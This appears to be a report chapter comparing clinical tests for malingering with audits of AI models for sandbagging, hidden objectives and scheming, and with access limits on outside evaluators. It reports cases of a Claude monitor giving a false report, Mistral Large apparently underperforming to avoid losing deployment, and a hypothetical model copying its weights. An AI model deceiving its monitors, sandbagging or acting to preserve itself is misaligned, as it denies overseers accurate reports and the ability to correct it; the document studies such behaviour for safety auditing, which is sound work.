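The problem is more serious when a judge is related to the model under investigation. Before their game, Treutlein and colleagues checked how often each model committed sabotage. Their judge was one of the two harmless versions of Claude, from which they had trained all the other models. During the game, the human researcher found a transcript in which this same version, acting as a monitor, gave a false and misleading report. That is a good reason to have a judge from another developer, or a person, check a sample of the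 same transcripts, though it doesn't show that the version's earlier judgements were wrong.

Auditors can measure how often judges make the same errors by giving them the same set of transcripts with known answers. If two judges each miss 20% of the deceptive transcripts and their errors are independent, both will miss about 4% of them. If both miss 15%, the second judge adds very little. Judges may share fewer errors if they work from different evidence, for example if one reads the model's reasoning and the other sees only its actions.

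The most direct way to test a complete set of checks is to choose the rule for combining them in advance, then run the whole set on harmless models. The 59 harmless models needed to show that a single check's false alarm rate is below 5% are also enough for the combined rule, if none of them fails it. This holds however strongly the checks are correlated, because the auditor counts joint failures instead of calculating their rate.

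## Moving from a failed check to a conclusion about motive

A person or model that fails a well-chosen set of checks has probably given unreliable answers, but the failures don't show why. A claimant may fail three memory tests to win a lawsuit or because of severe depression. A model may underperform to protect a goal or because it misunderstood the task. Clinicians have written criteria for deciding when failed checks support a finding of malingering, which requires both intention and an external incentive.

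### The Slick criteria

Slick, Sherman and Iverson published the best-known criteria in 1999. In the review by Darzi and colleagues, researchers used them to classify 28 of the 46 groups of examinees. The criteria cover faked cognitive problems and have four parts:

- Criterion A is a substantial external incentive, such as a compensation claim.
- Criterion B is evidence from tests. This can be a below-chance score, a failed validity check, or scores that conflict with the person's behaviour, records or relatives' accounts.
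- Criterion C is evidence from self-report, such as a history that conflicts with the records or exaggerated symptoms on a questionnaire.
- Criterion D is that no psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition fully explains the evidence.

The grade of certainty depends on which evidence the clinician has.

| Grade | Evidence, in addition to an incentive | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | A below-chance score on a forced-choice test | Excluded |
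| Probable | Two kinds of test evidence, or one from tests and one from self-report | Excluded |
| Possible | Self-report evidence only | Excluded |
| Possible | Enough for a higher grade | Not excluded |

The same three researchers revised the criteria in 2020 and simplified the grades. According to Bosso and colleagues, the new version also covers physical and psychiatric symptoms. Evidence from the examination can now be either failed validity checks or "compelling inconsistencies" in the person's behavior. Criterion C is now a comparison with outside evidence, namely the normal course of the illness, the records and reliable informants.

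Everyone in a compensation case has an incentive, so Criterion A does little to separate honest people from dishonest ones. Criterion D is much harder to meet. Bosso and colleagues list rival explanations that a clinician may need to consider, and several go beyond ordinary illness. In malingering by proxy, a parent or spouse pressures the person into feigning. In secondary malingering, the person feigns because a severe condition such as schizophrenia has damaged their self-control or their understanding of their actions. Someone with neurocognitive hypochondriasis is convinced they have a brain impairment but gets normal test scores.

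The man under house arrest in their case report shows how criterion D can leave a case unresolved. He had left prison because of his declining health, so he had an incentive to appear ill. His dementia-level score conflicted with his clean brain scans and fairly normal vocabulary. But his wife described a sudden loss of independence over the previous year, and several years earlier doctors had diagnosed dissociative amnesia, a memory loss with a psychological cause. His wife isn't a neutral informant, and the old diagnosis may have been wrong. Still, on these facts the 1999 criteria would support "possible" malingering at most.

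Specialists also differ on how to treat below-chance scores. Slick and colleagues gave them the highest grade, while Darzi and colleagues rated a study's method "weak" if it relied on them without clinical corroboration. Both positions are defensible. A below-chance score is strong evidence about the person who produces it, but so few people score below chance that a study relying on these scores would count most exaggerators as honest.

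### Leonhard's critique

In a two-part critique published in *Neuropsychology Review* in 2023, Christoph Leonhard challenged the statistics behind findings of malingering. He argued that validity tests overlap, so a second failure often repeats the information in the first. He also argued that the usual rules for combining tests probably miss their accuracy targets under most realistic conditions.

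The second part criticised how researchers validate the tests. Many studies leave out people whose status is unclear, and Leonhard found that accuracy fell well below the claimed levels after accounting for them. The published sensitivity of the Erdodi Index has this problem because it excludes borderline scores. Leonhard also reviewed about 20 years of validation studies of the TOMM and rated every one as having a high risk of bias. Better studies may not be possible until researchers have an indisputable way to establish who is malingering.

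The journal published three replies. Jewsbury agreed that multiplying likelihood ratios is wrong unless the tests are independent both among honest people and among malingerers, but thought that Leonhard had overlooked some assumptions. Faust agreed that clinicians can become overconfident, and added that the worse some study flaws are, the better they make a test look. Faust also pointed out that a person can be both injured and malingering, which studies that compare two separate groups ignore. But Faust thought Leonhard's conclusions might be more negative than the evidence justified, and called the methods "advancing, but not yet advanced".

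Bush asked whether findings of malingering still meet the *Daubert* standard, which US federal courts use to decide if expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Leonhard answered that the three commentaries made the doubts about current practice more serious.

The critique is strongest against a clinician who multiplies several likelihood ratios and tells a court that a claimant is 98% likely to be malingering. It weakens the below-chance test less, because that test depends on the arithmetic of guessing and not on researchers having sorted people correctly. Other failures are still useful, since a clinician who follows the two-failure rule can report that the scores are invalid without saying why.

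### Drafting criteria for a model

AI auditors have no agreed equivalent of the Slick criteria. They could draft one by keeping the four parts and changing what counts as evidence.

The incentive is the hardest part to adapt. A clinician can assume that people want money and liberty, but nobody knows in advance what a model wants, or whether it wants anything, so the auditor has to show that an outcome affects the model's behaviour. The training record may show that the outcome was rewarded, or a scenario may state a consequence, for example that a high score will block deployment. The auditor can then reverse the consequence and see what changes, as OpenAI's researchers did with the quiz they gave o3. A password-locked model would not meet this criterion, because it underperforms whatever the consequence.

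For sandbagging, the test evidence could be a score worse than guessing would produce, or a sharp improvement after training on one correct answer. For a hidden objective, it could be a denial that conflicts with how the model behaves when nobody asks about the objective. Outside evidence would come from ordinary use, earlier versions and the training data.

The auditor then has to exclude innocent causes.

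| Innocent cause | Example | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Yew, a weak model that looked larger than it was | Train it briefly on correct answers |
| Confusion | Llama's false confessions of sandbagging | Reword the question and put it to a version without the suspect training |
| Role-play | Gemini, as a secret agent, reassuring the president | Offer the same choice without the character or story |
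| Misread objective | Mistaking a safety test for a test of persistence | State the real objective |
| Someone else's instruction | A password-locked model | Search the prompt and training data for the instruction |

The last row corresponds to malingering by proxy. A model may deceive a user because the company deploying it told it to. Such deception is a serious finding, but it is not evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

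Stating the real objective does not by itself distinguish misunderstanding from deception. A model that misread the task should improve when it learns what the auditor wants, but so should a deceptive model that now knows how to pass. To tell them apart, the auditor would also have to give the model reason to think that nobody will check its work. A model that had only misunderstood should still improve.

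Mistral Large comes close to meeting these criteria. It read a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths, which gave it a possible incentive to underperform. Some of its written reasoning described protecting its deployment, and its score rose when researchers added noise to its weights. But it may have read the note as an instruction to do badly. An auditor could test this by replacing the note with one saying that the developers want the model's best work whatever the consequences. If the model still underperformed, obedience would be a poor explanation. The published evidence covers only one model and 30 problems, so it seems to support a grade of "probable" at most.

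Even a case that met every criterion might establish a motive in only one situation. If an auditor finds that a model underperforms to stay deployed, this does not show that the model pursues deployment in other situations. "Deliberate underperformance" is therefore safer wording for the auditor's report than "hidden objective", just as "feigning" is safer than "malingering".

### Anecdotes and controls

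*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that research on AI scheming too often infers intent from striking anecdotes. It compares this work with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Enthusiasts were impressed when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace later studied videos of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and concluded that much of Nim's signing imitated what the teachers had just signed. The researchers see similar problems in AI research, including weak or missing controls and a readiness to describe models in terms of human intentions.

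Anthropic later made a mistake of this kind when it relied on its models' own statements to explain why they had attacked real systems.

A defender of scheming research could reply that one anecdote can show that something is possible. If a model copies its weights to another server even once, a developer doesn't need to know how often this happens before improving security. This is a good reason to publish anecdotes, but the developer still wouldn't know the model's motive. The model could have been protecting itself, following a badly worded instruction or playing a part.

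Controlled experiments are a better answer because their results are much harder to explain away than a single transcript. The two versions of o3's quiz, the edited transcripts in the anti-scheming study and the replays of the Mythos 5 incident all let researchers compare a model's behaviour under nearly identical conditions. Such comparisons can establish what the behaviour depends on, but they provide less evidence for a lasting goal, which would have to show up across many unrelated tasks.

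### Where to set the threshold

Someone eventually has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Let *p* be the probability that the evaluee is deceptive, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it does harm only if the evaluee is honest. Not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

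$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The probability threshold for concluding that a system has a hidden motive is 90% if a false accusation is nine times worse than a miss, and 10% if a miss is nine times worse.

The threshold also determines how much evidence the examiner needs. The odds of deception must exceed *F*/*M*, so the likelihood ratio of the evidence must exceed *F*/*M* divided by the odds before testing.

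| Evaluee | Probability before testing | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation claimant | 35% | 90% | 17 |
| Ordinary patient | 10% | 90% | 81 |
| AI model | 1% | 10% | 11 |
| AI model | 0.1% | 10% | 111 |

Two failures on average performance validity tests have a combined likelihood ratio of about 48 if the tests are independent. That is enough for the claimant but not for the ordinary patient. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the combined ratio drops to about 15, which isn't enough for the claimant either. The overlap between tests that Leonhard describes can therefore change the conclusion about a claimant.

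If the automated investigator in *AuditBench* has a false alarm rate of 5%, its positive findings have a likelihood ratio of 11.6. That is just enough to justify acting if the prior probability of a hidden objective is 1%, but far too little if it is 0.1%. Because hidden objectives may be rare, even a cautious auditor may need strong evidence before acting.

Clinicians would usually rather miss a malingerer than falsely accuse an honest claimant. An honest claimant who is labelled a malingerer can lose an income and a reputation, and the label may stay in their medical records for years. Missing a malingerer costs an insurer money, which it can spread over many customers. The tests reflect this preference, with pass marks set so that at least 90% of honest people pass. The same preference would be less appropriate when assessing a pilot who might be hiding seizures.

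Auditors have more reason than clinicians to risk a false alarm. The developer loses time and revenue, but the model has no benefits claim to lose, as a person wrongly judged to be malingering might. If auditors miss a hidden objective, the model could reach millions of users or help train its successors. European rules also favour caution. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to choose testing methods that minimise the risk of deception, including sandbagging.

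The two mistakes often harm different people, however. The developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, while users and the public bear much of the harm from a miss. A developer that considers only the harm to itself will therefore set the threshold too high. An insurer has the opposite bias, since it saves money when a clinician wrongly rejects a claim. It would help to have someone with no stake in the result choose the threshold, or at least to publish it before the audit begins.

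A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If an auditor accused every model that had a 10% probability of being deceptive, nine in ten accusations would be wrong, and developers would soon start ignoring them with good reason.

### Responses short of an accusation

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by deciding on each possible response separately. Another day of testing wastes little if the model is harmless, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of a hidden motive than a public accusation does. The figures below are invented to show how the thresholds could differ.

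| Response | Cost if the model is harmless | Loss prevented if it is deceptive | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run further tests | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Restrict its access and monitor it closely | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Delay its release | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Announce that it has a hidden objective | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The announcement has a high threshold partly because the earlier steps would already have prevented most of the harm.

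OpenAI took some of these steps with a model trained for very long tasks, and did not need to establish the model's motive to do so. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use, and the company paused access. It then built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole task runs, and restored limited access.

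Clinicians have similar options. They can repeat an assessment on another day, or write that the scores probably underestimate the person's ability and that they can't determine the cause. They can also describe a discrepancy, such as the one between the bookkeeper's memory complaints and the video from her market stall, and leave the court to draw its own conclusion.

Retraining is a riskier response. If a developer retrains a suspect model until it passes the check, the model may learn only how to pass. The developer should at least keep a copy of the original so that an auditor can keep investigating, and test the new version with checks that weren't used in the retraining.

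### Wording a clean result

When a patient passes every check, the clinician can write that the assessment found no evidence of invalid performance, but not that the patient was honest, because a good test misses about three in ten feigners.

Conclusions about models need the same care. In its December 2025 summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Apollo Research described the model's capability and propensity for scheming as "broadly comparable to other recent frontier models" and said the model was "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming". Apollo distinguished what the model can do from what it tends to do, and limited its reassurance to catastrophic harm. But the comparison with other models is reassuring only if those models are safe, and readers can't tell what probability "unlikely" means.

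Two months later, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of a version of Claude Opus 4.6. Auditors need to be able to decline. If they have to choose between a pass and a fail, they will tend to pass a model when the evidence is too weak to support either, and readers may take the pass as a finding of safety.

When an audit finds no evidence of a hidden objective, the report would be more useful if it included the accuracy of the methods. For example, the auditor could write that the same methods had found 58% of planted behaviours in a named set of model organisms. Adding the false alarm rate would let readers update their own estimates of whether the model has a hidden objective. The auditor should warn that a naturally occurring objective might be harder to find than a planted one. The auditor should also list any failed checks they consider false alarms, and explain why.

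### Who employs the assessor

In medicine, conclusions can depend on who does the assessing. Darzi and colleagues cite a Norwegian trial that randomly assigned 5,888 people to an independent assessment or to usual care. The independent assessors recommended less sick leave than the treating doctor in 29% of cases and more in only 3%. The trial doesn't show who was right. A treating doctor may be too sympathetic, while patients may suspect that an assessor hired by an insurer represents the insurer.

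An AI developer that audits its own model is in a much more awkward position than the treating doctor, because it also profits from the model. Outside assessors have less at stake, but they need the developer's permission to see most of the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough, because a model could do serious damage while the developer is using it internally, and the risk depends partly on the developer's monitoring.

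In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of their pilots in some detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions for Apollo Research.

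| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception |
| OpenAI can request redaction of | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
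| Other limits on publication | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor can disclose | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

The right to disclose these limits is valuable because, if OpenAI redacts the evidence for a finding, readers will at least know they are taking it on trust. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its report easier to compare with others that use the standard.

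The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious limitation. If Transluce found deception in an internal model but none in the released ones, its public report could look the same as if it had found no deception at all. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the unredacted version, so someone outside the company's management would know. A clean public report is therefore evidence about the released models only.

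Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, which removes one conflict of interest, although OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and has to approve the staff it sends. Another conflict remains because Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide what access it gets. An assessor in that position has a reason to avoid offending the developer even if nobody applies any pressure.

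Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which can be useful, but a developer shouldn't present such work as an independent audit. METR has a narrow subject but more freedom, and will set its own priorities while looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

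The four assessors mostly assess different subjects, so they won't do much to check each other's work. Darzi and colleagues cite a review in which experts often disagreed about whether the same patient could work, with a median reliability of 0.45. There is little reason to expect AI auditors to agree more closely. Having two of them examine the same evidence separately would show how much a verdict depends on the assessor.

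### Disclosing access

Critics say the access is much narrower than Altman's promise suggested, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an employee with a concern about a model might reasonably keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

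Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers. But the report should still describe the model as the assessor found it, because a problem is evidence about how the developer trains models even after the developer fixes it.

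Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising an assessment around a developer's specific safety claims, which the assessor tries to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's pilot covers four:

1. Nothing in training gave models an incentive for subversion.
2. Even demanding tests fail to provoke subversion.
3. No model has tried subversion while OpenAI was using it internally.
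4. If a model planned subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning that led to it.

With separate claims, an assessor can reach a different verdict on each and show which ones it could not assess.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing. Nightingale considers the access insufficient to assess the claims. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

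If Meinke's description is right and the scope doesn't widen, Apollo Research could perhaps test the first claim for that part of training. It would have almost no evidence about the third claim, since records from one part of training don't show what models did when OpenAI's staff used them. The report should then mark the third claim "not assessed" in its summary, where readers who skip the section on limitations will see it.
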